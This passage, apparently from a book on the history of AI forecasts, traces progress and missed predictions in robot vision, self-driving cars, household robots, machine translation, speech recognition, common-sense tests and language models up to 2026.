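Researchers first avoided these problems by choosing simple scenes. In his 1963 doctoral thesis at MIT, Roberts wrote a program that found where the brightness changed sharply in a photograph of solid blocks and fitted straight lines to those places. It then searched for a way to stretch, turn and combine three stored shapes (a cube, a wedge and a six-sided prism) so that their edges matched the lines. Once it found a match, it could draw the blocks from another side.

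Recovering three dimensions from a flat picture was an achievement, but the program relied on everything in view being a flat-faced solid built from those three shapes. It had no shape to match with a cup, for example, because a cup has curved sides.

Shakey, the robot in Darrach's Life article, worked in a similar world. Its designers developed it from 1966 to 1972. It had wheels, a television camera, a range finder, bump sensors and a radio link to a large computer in another room. A planning program searched for a sequence of actions that would reach a given goal. In one task, Shakey had to push a block off a platform it couldn't climb, so it first pushed a ramp against the platform and then rolled up the ramp.

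The planning was impressive, and route-finding software still uses A*, a search method that came out of the project. The vision was much weaker. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, later pointed out how much the researchers had simplified the surroundings to make it possible. They lit the rooms carefully, painted the walls one color and fitted dark baseboards so that the edge of the floor made a clear line. The obstacles were large painted blocks and wedges.

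### The Stanford Cart

In the early 1960s, engineers built the Stanford Cart, a wheeled platform with a television camera, to study the remote control of a lunar rover. In *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover*, Moravec (1983) explained how his program drove the Cart through ordinary clutter, using only the camera to avoid obstacles.

1. The Cart stopped and slid its camera along a 52-centimeter track, taking nine pictures.
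2. The program picked about 30 distinctive patches in the middle picture, preferably corners with strong contrast.
3. It searched for the same patches in the other eight. A near object shifts more from picture to picture than a distant one, so the size of the shift gives the distance. Nine pictures make 36 pairs, and in most cases the correct matches agreed on a distance while the wrong ones scattered.
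4. It planned a path that kept well clear of every patch, drove the Cart a little under a meter, and started again.

Each step took 10 to 15 minutes, and a 20-meter course took about five hours. By 1971, an earlier student had the Cart following a white line at about 0.8 miles an hour, according to *1960 – Stanford Cart* on Cyberneticzoo, a site on the history of robots. The Cart was roughly 300 times slower when it had to find its own way around furniture, even with a better computer.

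Several runs succeeded, but others failed in ways that would be hard to predict from watching a child. The program never missed a chair placed in front of the Cart, but half the time it missed trees and rocks that Moravec had made out of clean white cardboard, because their blank sides gave it no patches to track. On an outdoor run, the Cart drove into one of them. The sun also moved while the program calculated, so shadows shifted by up to half a meter between steps, and the program tended to track their high-contrast edges.

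The cardboard shapes were flat-faced solids, much like those Roberts and the Summer Vision Project had chosen as the easy first case. Moravec's method found them harder to detect than a chair, with its many legs and corners. Success with bricks was therefore a poor guide to how soon programs would be able to deal with cups and chairs.

Moravec blamed some of the failures on fixable faults in the program, and his later tests with the recorded pictures support him. He also expected new hardware to run at least ten times as fast, but each meter would still have taken a minute or more. In an introduction reprinted in Cyberneticzoo's *1981-3 – Pluto CMU Rover*, he wrote that the problem had been "harder than I had guessed", and he later drew on this experience in his evolutionary argument.

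### Brooks's robots without maps

As a student at Stanford, Brooks had helped Moravec with the Cart. He concluded that Shakey and the Cart had trouble because they sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, planned, and only then moved. In a 1986 paper he proposed building a robot in layers instead, each connecting sensors directly to motors. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things. The next makes it wander, and a higher one makes it head for places it can see. Each layer works without waiting for the ones above it, so the robot always has something sensible to do.

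The robot Herbert, which Brooks's student Jonathan Connell built in the late 1980s, collected empty soda cans from offices. One part of its program drove it until a can was in front of its arm. The arm started to reach whenever the wheels stopped turning, without any message from the part that drove the robot. Another robot, Genghis, had six legs and weighed about a kilogram. It walked over rough ground using 57 simple programs and no map of the ground.

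These machines moved at a normal pace through places nobody had prepared, which neither Shakey nor the Cart could do. Brooks's approach also led to a successful product. iRobot, a company he co-founded, started selling the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. Early models covered a floor by spiraling, following walls and bouncing off furniture.

But nobody could have told Herbert to fetch the blue cup from upstairs, because it had nowhere to store the fact that there was one. Brooks hoped researchers could keep adding layers until they reached something like human intelligence, but this didn't happen. From 2015 some Roombas used a camera to build a map, and driverless cars rely on detailed models of the road and what is on it. Brooks was right that models made robots slow and fragile in the 1980s, but faster computers and better vision later removed much of that objection.

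Robots that walk on two legs took longer to develop than robots that walk on six. At the 2015 final of a robotics competition run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, several humanoids fell over while trying to open doors or climb steps, and the winner could kneel down and roll on wheels. Since then, engineers have increasingly trained walking programs by trial and error in simulation, where falls do no damage. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research institute Epoch AI, mentions a humanoid that its maker, Unitree, showed walking in snow at −47 °C for several hours.

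### What changed in 2012

An annual contest was the turning point for computer vision. In 2007 Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began to assemble ImageNet, a collection of millions of web photographs, and paid people online to check what each one showed. The contest, first held in 2010, used about 1.2 million of these photographs, in 1,000 categories. Programs learned from the labeled photographs, then made five guesses about each new one. A program made an error if none of its guesses matched the correct label.

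| Year | Winner's error rate | Winner's method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Features designed by people |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Features designed by people |
| 2012 | 15.3% | Neural network with 8 layers |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Neural network with 22 layers |
| 2015 | 3.6% | Neural networks with up to 152 layers |

The runner-up in 2012 used the older methods and had an error rate of 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. At the earlier pace of 2.4 percentage points a year, the field would have needed more than four years to reach 15.3 percent.

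Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto built the 2012 winner, now known as AlexNet. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors at every position in the picture. Such a network can detect the curve of a handle anywhere without learning each position separately. AlexNet learned from its training examples to cope with different lighting, different viewpoints and partly hidden objects.

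One trained person who tried the contest's task had an error rate of about 5 percent, so by 2015 programs appeared to be better than people, though only on this kind of photograph. In 2019 researchers at MIT tested leading programs on pictures of household objects in odd positions, such as a chair on its back, and accuracy fell by 40 to 45 percentage points. Later networks, trained on far larger collections, recovered much of the loss.

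### What a forecaster could have known in 1988

Most of the ideas in AlexNet were old. Kunihiko Fukushima described a network of this general design in 1980. Backpropagation, a method for calculating how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusting it accordingly, became widely known in 1986. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories combined the two to read handwritten zip codes.

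| Ingredient | Could a forecaster in 1988 have known? |
|---|---|
| The design of the network | Yes |
| The training method | Yes, though few people thought it would work for photographs |
| Much faster hardware | The trend, yes. That it would come from chips for video games, no |
| A million labeled photographs | No. The World Wide Web did not exist |
| How much data and computing would be enough | No |

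Hardware alone would have ruled out AlexNet in 1988. Krizhevsky trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards, which together could do about 3.2 trillion operations a second. The Cray Y-MP, the leading supercomputer of 1988, could do at most about 2.7 billion. At those peak speeds, the same training would have taken the Cray 16 to 20 years.

A forecaster who knew the size of that gap could have made a calculation like the one for chess. But its size depends on how large a network the task needs, which nobody knew until a network of that size worked. Moravec did try to estimate how much computing vision needs, based on the retina, in a book published that same year. The data was harder to foresee, because the pictures came from millions of people who put photographs online for reasons unrelated to AI. A careful forecaster in 1988 could have said that neural networks might succeed at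 vision once computers were thousands of times faster, but could hardly have justified a specific date.

### Promises about driverless cars

A driverless car has to make decisions at speed as well as see, and early progress was again quick. In 2004 DARPA offered a prize for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert, and the best entry travelled a little over 7 miles. A year later five vehicles finished a course of similar length. In 2007 six completed a course of mock city streets with other traffic. Google started its own project in 2009, and promises of driverless cars by specific dates followed.

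| Year | Who | Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars | 2017 | Driverless rides for the public began in 2020, near Phoenix |
| 2013 | Nissan | Several affordable self-driving models on sale | 2020 | Missed |
| 2016 | Ford | Cars without steering wheels, in large numbers, carrying paying passengers | 2021 | Missed. Ford gave up the project in 2022 |
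| 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
| 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed |

These cases are famous, so they make the industry as a whole look more wrong than it was. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said in 2016 that the technology might take three years in some places and thirty in others, a prediction that has held up well. The people in the table also had investors to impress, while Minsky and Simon mostly did not.

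The reasoning was still close to that of the 1960s. A car that handles an ordinary street can deal with the situations that come up every minute, and the remaining difficulties are rare. In a 2016 RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is safer than people. Americans suffer about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. If a fleet has the same death rate *r*, the chance that it drives *N* miles without a death is about e^(−*rN*). To show with 95 percent confidence that it is safer, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which brings this chance below 5 percent but is far more than any demonstration could cover.

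### Driverless cars in 2026

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In November it operated in 15 US cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). The best figures on the service come from California, where the state regulator publishes the data companies must report. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) examines the figures for July to September.

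- Passengers took about 1.53 million driverless rides in September, 50 percent more than a year before.
- The cars drove 33.3 million miles in the quarter, 47.9 percent of them with no passenger.
- Remote staff had to help a stopped car 161,824 times, or about once every 200 miles.
- Waymo reported 201 collisions, counting any contact however slight, which is 6 per million miles.

So Brin's forecast has come true for people in some cities, several years late. Waymo also claims, based on its own analysis, that its cars have 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries. The analysis covers far more driving than any earlier claim did, and injuries are common enough to measure over that distance, so Waymo's cars probably do have fewer crashes with injuries.

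Driverless cars fail mostly in unusual situations. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways on November 11, after three of them entered a closed construction area and another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The company had already recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June because of construction zones, and about 3,000 the previous December because cars had passed stopped school buses.

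Waymo's cars are better than people at the attentive, repetitive part of driving but worse at working out what an unusual scene means. A new human driver who sees cones, flashing lights and workers understands that the road is closed, even without having practiced on construction sites. A comparison of injuries would not count the November construction incident against Waymo, because nobody was hurt.

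### Robots in the home

Handling objects is the least advanced of the three abilities. In a February 2026 review of six household jobs, Rivière and Denain attribute this partly to the precision it requires and the contact forces it involves. A robot crossing a room can be ten centimeters off course without harm, but one reaching for a glass can't. Simulation also imitates contact forces less well than movement through space.

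| Job | Best results | Their rating |
|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | 95 percent success on T-shirts and shorts, 75 percent on harder items such as jeans | Validated in lab |
| Tidying a bedroom | All parts shown, some in unfamiliar homes, but often not at the first try | Validated in lab |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Different robots load a dishwasher or wipe counters, and none does the whole job | Significant limits |
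| Taking out the trash | No robot has removed the bag from an indoor bin or tied it | Significant limits |
| Watering plants | Water on the leaves and the floor | Significant limits |
| Cooking simple meals | A sandwich and an omelet, but no pasta or salad | Early research |

Most of this evidence comes from the companies that make the robots, which choose the room, the objects and usually the video clip. Commercial use is stronger evidence because customers can complain. DYNA Robotics reported folding more than 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, 99 percent of them to an acceptable standard. Amazon has a robot arm that picks and stows a wide range of goods. In both cases the work is uniform or the company has designed the workspace around the robot, which a family can't do with its kitchen.

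Stanford University's BEHAVIOR Challenge is the best source of independent test results. In 2025 teams submitted programs for 50 household jobs, each several minutes long, and the organizers scored them on cases the teams had not seen. The winning program, by Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, completed the job in 12.4 percent of its attempts, and a team from NVIDIA came second with 11.4 percent, according to results published by the winners' group, the Robot Learning Collective. With credit for partly finished jobs, the winner scored 26 percent.

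The contest used realistic household tasks but took place entirely in simulation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a success rate of 12 percent on "real household tasks", and eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces that figure to this result. The figure is a poor estimate of what the best robots could do in an actual home. It could be too low, because the companies with the most advanced household robots weren't among the top five teams, or too high, because simulated kitchens are simpler than real ones.

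Compounding errors can explain how robots succeed 95 percent of the time at folding shirts but only 12 percent of the time at whole jobs. If a job takes 20 steps and a robot gets each one right 95 percent of the time, with no chance to correct a mistake, it finishes the job 36 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, it finishes 12 percent of the time. Moravec had the same problem with the Cart, which needed about 20 moves in a row to cross a room. Robots can finish more jobs if they notice mistakes and try again, and some now do. Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026) doubled the number of jobs in the contest to 100 and supplied 20,000 recorded demonstrations by people, totaling about 1,950 hours.

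## Translation, speech and common sense

Written language seemed easier for a computer to process than a photograph, because it is already divided into letters and words. A translation program also doesn't have to find edges in an image or control motors. Researchers first showed one to the public in 1954, twelve years before the Summer Vision Project, and the demonstration went so well that they expected a practical system within a few years.

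### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On January 7, 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences in Latin letters, and an IBM 701 printed them in English. IBM had developed the system with Leon Dostert of Georgetown University. In a front-page New York Times story, *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, Plumb (1954) wrote that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the machine could store.

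The system was tiny. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* describes a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings, six rules and a little over sixty sentences. Most of the sentences were about chemistry, and many followed the same pattern, as in "TNT is prepared out of coal" and "Ammonite is prepared out of saltpeter".

The rules used numbers attached to dictionary entries. The Russian for "major general" is *gyeneral mayor*. The entry for *mayor* had the number 110, which made the program look back for a word with the number 21. *Gyeneral* had that number, so the program printed the two words in reverse order.

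Reporters were also told that the program could resolve ambiguity. The stem *ugl-* can mean "angle" or "coal", and the program chose by the ending, translating *ugla* as "angle" and *uglya* as "coal". The stem was ambiguous only because the dictionary left off the endings. *Ugla* and *uglya* are forms of two Russian words with different spellings, so no Russian reader would confuse them.

Dostert forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" computers might well be translating several languages in important fields. He also guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which is 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary with only about 17 times as many rules. The demonstration gave no support for that ratio, because its designers had built the system around a fixed set of sentences. IBM's press release warned that even this small piece of two languages had taken two and a half times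 as many computer instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile, but few reporters repeated the warning.

### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom MIT had appointed in 1951 to study the prospects of machine translation, became its best-known critic. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) based his argument on a simple story. John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play.

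1. A translator normally has to choose between the meanings, because other languages use different words for them.
2. Grammar is no help, since both meanings are nouns that can follow "in the".
3. A reader chooses the playpen at once, knowing that a toy box is too big for a writing pen but fits in a playpen.
4. Neither the story nor an ordinary dictionary gives these sizes, so a program would need knowledge about objects as well as words.
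5. The next ambiguous sentence will depend on some other fact. A program that always chose correctly would therefore need a "universal encyclopedia", which Bar-Hillel called "utterly chimerical".

Bar-Hillel's colleagues replied that someone could supply a machine with the facts. He answered that what people know is in a sense infinite. Anyone who knows that there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them all, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

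Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had suggested a simpler solution, which was to look at enough words on either side of an ambiguous word to make its meaning clear. Bar-Hillel objected that this works only for an intelligent reader, and that nearby words can mislead a program. For example, one that takes "pen" to mean a writing instrument whenever "inkstand" is nearby will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but get "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

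Bar-Hillel also warned against judging progress by how much ambiguity a program had removed. Suppose a program reduces the possible versions of a twenty-word sentence from tens of thousands to 81, leaving four words with three possible translations each (3^4 = 81). The work looks almost finished, but he thought the remainder would take many times the effort already spent, and that a few percent would always be out of reach. Developers of driverless cars later had much the same experience with rare situations.

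The argument was narrower than its title suggests. Bar-Hillel admitted that he didn't know how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the survey to which he attached the argument, he concluded that good translation needed a human editor, and he expected useful partly mechanized translation soon. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts. This doesn't follow from the pen example, which shows that a program needs knowledge but not that it could never acquire it.

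### What the ALPAC committee found

In 1964 the US agencies that paid for machine translation set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce, who had argued with McCarthy and Minsky in 1961. One member, Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, had worked on machine translation and already broadly agreed with Bar-Hillel's criticism (Oettinger 1963).

The committee's report, ALPAC (1966), found "no machine translation of general scientific text" that was useful without human editing, and none in immediate prospect. It included four programs' translations of a Russian article on space biology. The US Air Force's program produced "cages of different fabrics" where the author meant cells of different tissues, because Russian uses one word for "cell" and "cage" and another for "tissue" and "fabric". Another program printed alternatives, such as "onion/bow", and left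 the reader to choose.

These mistakes resemble Bar-Hillel's example but are easier to avoid. A program could have chosen "cells" based on the many biological words nearby, without the information about objects' sizes that Bar-Hillel's example requires.

ALPAC also reported a 1965 study that tested how well people could read machine translations compared with human translations of the same documents.

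| | Unedited machine translation | Edited machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, comprehension | 29% lower | 13% lower |
| Physics, reading speed | 21% slower | 11% slower |
| Earth sciences, comprehension | 25% lower | 23% lower |
| Earth sciences, reading speed | 21% slower | 11% slower |

So readers could learn a good deal even from the unedited output. The committee based its case as much on economics as on quality. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in a month, and studies suggested that a scientist could learn to read Russian papers in 200 hours or less.

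ALPAC invited readers to compare the new samples with sentences from the 1954 demonstration, which were easier to read. In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) considers the comparison a major flaw, because the newer programs had to translate text that nobody had prepared for them, and two of the four were still prototypes. The criticism is fair, but the comparison shows that the 1954 sentences had revealed little about how well programs could translate ordinary text.

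The report ended substantial US government funding for about the next twenty years. Hutchins adds that people sometimes exaggerate its effect. Projects at Harvard and at the universities of Washington and Michigan had already ended, Georgetown had received no money since 1963, and work in Texas continued until 1975. He also thinks the government had spent closer to $12 million or $13 million on the research, not the $20 million ALPAC stated.

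The report was right to call quick success very unlikely, since general translation remained poor for decades. Victor Yngve, who led the MIT project, was also right. He told the committee he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but that it was "anybody's guess" when researchers would have the necessary knowledge. Machine translation succeeded sooner in narrow domains. From 1977 a Canadian program called Météo translated weather bulletins, which have a small vocabulary and few sentence patterns.

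### Five years of speech research

Lawrence Roberts, who had written the program for recognizing solid blocks, was directing ARPA's computing office by 1971. He wanted a computer that could understand 10,000 words spoken by anyone, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). An advisory group that included Newell recommended a smaller goal, and Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years.

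Raj Reddy led the work on speech understanding at Carnegie Mellon University. His *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* gives the exact targets the group set. A system had to accept connected speech from many speakers on a restricted subject, with a 1,000-word vocabulary. It had to misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of sentences and use no more than about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech.

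*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, gives the results from 1976. The third column shows the average number of words the system's grammar allowed at each point in a sentence.

| System | Test | Possible next words | Sentences misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Carnegie Mellon) | 184 sentences, 5 speakers | 33 | 5% |
| Hearsay-II (Carnegie Mellon) | 22 sentences, 1 speaker | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% |
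| HWIM (Bolt, Beranek and Newman) | 124 sentences, 3 speakers | 196 | 56% |
| SDC (System Development Corporation) | 54 sentences, 1 speaker | 105 | 76% |

Harpy met every target and used less than a tenth of the computing allowed. Reddy, who had led the winning group, called the research program one of the few cases in AI of a five-year prediction that came true on time and within budget. Some of the agency's managers thought the program had failed, because the organizers hadn't settled the details of the tests in advance. The agency canceled the planned second five years, according to the National Research Council, and returned to speech research on a large scale only in 1984, with test rules that everyone had accepted beforehand.

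The table explains part of the dispute. HWIM had to choose among six times as many words as Harpy, so the two error rates don't measure the same task. Harpy also depended on a closed domain. Its designers combined every sentence the grammar allowed into one large network of sounds. The program followed the paths that best matched the recording and dropped the rest as it went. It couldn't recognize a sentence outside the grammar because the network had no path for it.

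Experts had expected that going beyond such limits would take programs with extensive knowledge of grammar, meaning and the subject of conversation, and perhaps breakthroughs in AI. Instead, most of the progress came from statistics. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, which Reddy wrote with James Baker and a colleague, traces the change to programs such as Baker's Dragon, from the same laboratory. Dragon looked for the most probable words, given how they sound and how often people say them in that order. Linguists knew that language is more complicated than this, but a model can predict the next word fairly well even if it describes language incorrectly.

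Reddy predicted in 1976 that a $20,000 system for connected speech would be possible within ten years. Such a system took longer to arrive but cost much less. In the late 1970s, a program that Baker and his wife Janet wrote at IBM needed about an hour to decode one sentence from a 1,000-word vocabulary. Their own company started selling dictation software for ordinary continuous speech in 1997, with a 23,000-word vocabulary. In 2016 Microsoft reported that its system made about as many errors as professional transcribers on a standard set of recorded telephone calls.

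The same approach then changed translation. From the late 1980s, researchers from IBM's speech group trained a program on the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament, which are published in both English and French. The program counted which words and phrases tended to correspond, without any hand-written grammar rules. Google began offering statistical translation in 2006 and began replacing it with neural networks in 2016.

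### Cyc

By the 1980s many researchers had extended arguments about ambiguity like Bar-Hillel's and Dreyfus's to conclude that understanding language was "AI-complete", meaning that a machine could do it properly only if it could do everything else people do with their minds. On this view, good translation would arrive together with human-level AI.

In 1984, at a research consortium in Texas, Douglas Lenat set out to write the universal encyclopedia anyway. His project, Cyc, aimed to state common sense in a formal language so that a program could reason with it. Its entries were facts too obvious for a printed encyclopedia, like the fact that a person who dies stays dead.

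In one demonstration, a user asked for pictures of happy people, and Cyc found one with a caption about a man watching his daughter learn to walk. The caption doesn't mention happiness, but Cyc made the connection by combining several rules.

1. Parents love their children.
2. Learning to walk is an important achievement for a child.
3. People are happy when someone they love achieves something important.

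This is an answer to Bar-Hillel's point about the chairs, because Cyc could derive facts that nobody had entered. But each rule had exceptions, and people had to find and enter those too. In a 1990 progress report, Lenat and Ramanathan Guha argued that the project might be complete in about five years. By 2017 Cyc held about 25 million rules and facts, which had taken well over 1,000 person-years of work, but it still could not reliably read an ordinary newspaper. Companies used it for some specialized tasks, but the leading translation and conversation systems did not use it.

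### The Winograd schema test

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist in Toronto, proposed a test of common sense that a program couldn't pass by joking or changing the subject. He based it on an example that Terry Winograd had published in 1972. Each question has two versions that differ by a word or phrase.

> The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too big.

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar stays the same, so, as in the pen example, the choice depends on knowing how sizes and containers work. Levesque and his colleagues tried to avoid questions that a program could answer from word statistics. For example, they would not have used a sentence about a racing car and a school bus in which "it" was going fast, because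 "fast" appears so often near "racing car".

Guessing gives a score of 50 percent, and people score about 92 percent.

| Year | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best entry in a prize competition, on 60 related questions | 58% |
| 2018 | A group of language models from Google | 64% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI | 71% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, a language model trained further on about 40,000 similar questions | 90% |
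| 2020 | GPT-3, without training on such questions | 88% |

The competition offered $25,000 for scoring at least 90 percent and winning a second round, but no entry got past the first. Four years later, a program trained only on text came within a few points of human performance.

Some of this gain may be spurious. The main set had only 273 questions, and they were on the web, so language models could have learned them. Researchers found that some questions could be answered from word associations after all, and that models often got one version of a question right and its twin wrong, which someone who understood the sentence would be unlikely to do. In a 2022 review, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, several researchers who had helped create the test accepted that programs had beaten it but denied that this meant they had common sense.

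### Learning by predicting text

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers train one in roughly these steps.

1. They collect a very large amount of text and divide it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. They give the network part of a passage, and it calculates a probability for every token that might come next.
3. They compare the prediction with the actual next token. If the network gave that token probability *p*, its error is −ln *p*. A probability of 2 percent gives an error of 3.9, and 50 percent gives 0.7.
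4. They use backpropagation to adjust all the connections slightly, which reduces the error.
5. They repeat this for billions or trillions of tokens.
6. They train the network further on examples of instructions and good answers, and reward the answers that people prefer. Without this step, it might continue a question with more questions.

Translation and common sense both help reduce the error, although step 3 doesn't mention either. A network that has only learned which words are common will spread its guesses for the next word in "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase, so she bought a bigger" over thousands of nouns. A network whose connections reflect how containers work can give "suitcase" a high probability. Training keeps changes that improve such predictions, without anyone telling the network which facts about the world it needs.

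Translation improves in a similar way. Some web pages give a sentence in one language and then in another, so a network that can translate predicts the second version better. Words with similar meanings also appear in similar contexts across languages, which helps the network represent "dog" and "chien" alike even if it has seen few direct translations.

In 2019, OpenAI's researchers found it "surprising" that GPT-2 could translate French into English at all, because they had removed most pages in other languages from its training text, leaving about 10 megabytes of French. It scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches one by a person. A year later, GPT-3 scored 39.2 on the same test when given some examples in its instructions, about as well as systems built for translation. From English to French it scored only 32.6, well below the best specialized system's 45.6.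 By 2024, general language models ranked first for most language pairs in the main annual translation contest, though its organizers wrote in the title of their report that machine translation was "not solved yet".

GPT-3's perplexity, the exponential of its average error, was about 20 on a standard collection of newspaper text. This means that predicting the next word was as uncertain as choosing among about 20 equally likely words. Harpy's artificial grammar had allowed 33 words at each point, on one narrow subject. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Harpy's figure counts permitted words without weighing how likely each one is. Even so, they show how far prediction had replaced the restrictions that made early speech recognition possible.

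Weaver's idea turned out to be more useful than Bar-Hillel thought. A language model uses the words on either side, often thousands of them, as well as their order, which Bar-Hillel's inkstand example requires. But Bar-Hillel was right that the words alone aren't enough. The model interprets them using knowledge from its training text, so it has something like the encyclopedia he dismissed, stored across billions of connections that nobody wrote by hand.

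Bar-Hillel was wrong that no "imaginable program" could work out what "pen" means in "The box was in the pen." The view that translation is AI-complete, meaning that it requires human-level AI, was also wrong about translation as most people use it, because good machine translation arrived first.

In 2022, forecasters were still underrating how much a model could learn from text. That January, Yann LeCun, who had built the zip-code reader at Bell Laboratories, gave the example of an object on a table that moves when someone pushes the table. He believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. GPT-4 could answer such questions when OpenAI released it fourteen months later. LeCun's wider claim, that language models won't lead to human-level AI, doesn't depend on this example.

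### Turing tests in 2025

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran the experiment in which GPT-4.5 did so well. They recruited 284 people, some students and the rest paid online participants. Each interrogator questioned a person and a program at the same time for five minutes. In some conditions, the researchers gave the program detailed instructions to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture.

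By Turing's forecast, the figures in the last column should be 70 percent or less.

| Program | Interrogators who took it for the person | Interrogators who were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1, playing a character | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1, with brief instructions | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, with brief instructions | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, with brief instructions | 21% | 79% |

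Four of the six met Turing's figure, but that threshold is low. ELIZA missed it by only seven points, though it works by looking for keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the original version at MIT in the mid-1960s. In 2014 the organizers of another event announced that a program had passed because it fooled 10 of 30 judges, but with so few judges, luck could easily explain the difference between that result and ELIZA's.

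The time allowed also matters. Sharon Temtsin and colleagues, mostly at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, published a stricter experiment in January 2025 that followed Turing's description closely and set no time limit. All but one of their participants identified GPT-4 Turbo correctly. That model is older than GPT-4.5, so the two studies don't contradict each other, but neither shows how GPT-4.5 would do in an hour with a skilled questioner. Most of Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk about daily life and opinions, the kind of conversation that is most common in language models' training data and reveals least about reasoning.

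Turing's forecast, like Samuel's about conversation, has come true, but neither settles whether the machine has common sense.

### Common sense, or only tests of it

Some of the best evidence that language models do more than repeat familiar phrases comes from studying their internal activity. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found a pattern of activity that represented Texas as an intermediate step. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model had combined two facts, as Bar-Hillel said a translating machine would have to, rather than recalling a memorized link between Dallas and Austin.

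Anthropic was studying its own model, and its researchers wrote that their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiment shows that a model can make such an inference, but not that it does so reliably.

The evidence on the other side consists mostly of simple questions that models get wrong. In February 2026 the software company Opper asked 53 language models whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. On the first try, 42 of them recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Like Bar-Hillel's question, this one depends on an obvious fact that it doesn't mention. Most of the models seem to have followed the usual advice to walk short distances.

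But more than a quarter of the 10,000 people polled on the same question also chose walking, so counting the mistake only against machines would be Papert's "superhuman human" fallacy. Five of the models answered correctly all ten times, so not every language model has this failing.

Scores on trick questions of this kind have risen quickly. SimpleBench contains more than 200 of them, most of which its creator keeps private. The top model score on it rose from 42 percent in autumn 2024 to 76 percent in November 2025, compared with an average of 84 percent for nine people.

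Part of the disagreement is about what "common sense" means. If it means giving sensible answers to everyday questions, models have much of it, and researchers can measure how much they lack. Others, including LeCun, mean an internal model of the physical world that supports planning and action, and they would not accept any score on written questions as sufficient evidence. Published examples also lose their value as evidence once they enter the training text. A language model that correctly translates the story of John's toy box today may have learned the translation from one of the many accounts of Bar-Hillel's argument.

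## Explanations of why effortless skills were hard to program

By the 1980s several researchers had remarked that programs could do some things educated adults find difficult, but very little of what small children do without effort. Moravec gave the paradox named after him its best-known wording in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. The researchers who made such remarks were not all making the same claim.

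- Minsky (1986), in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, was writing about self-knowledge. In general, he thought, "we're least aware of what our minds do best".
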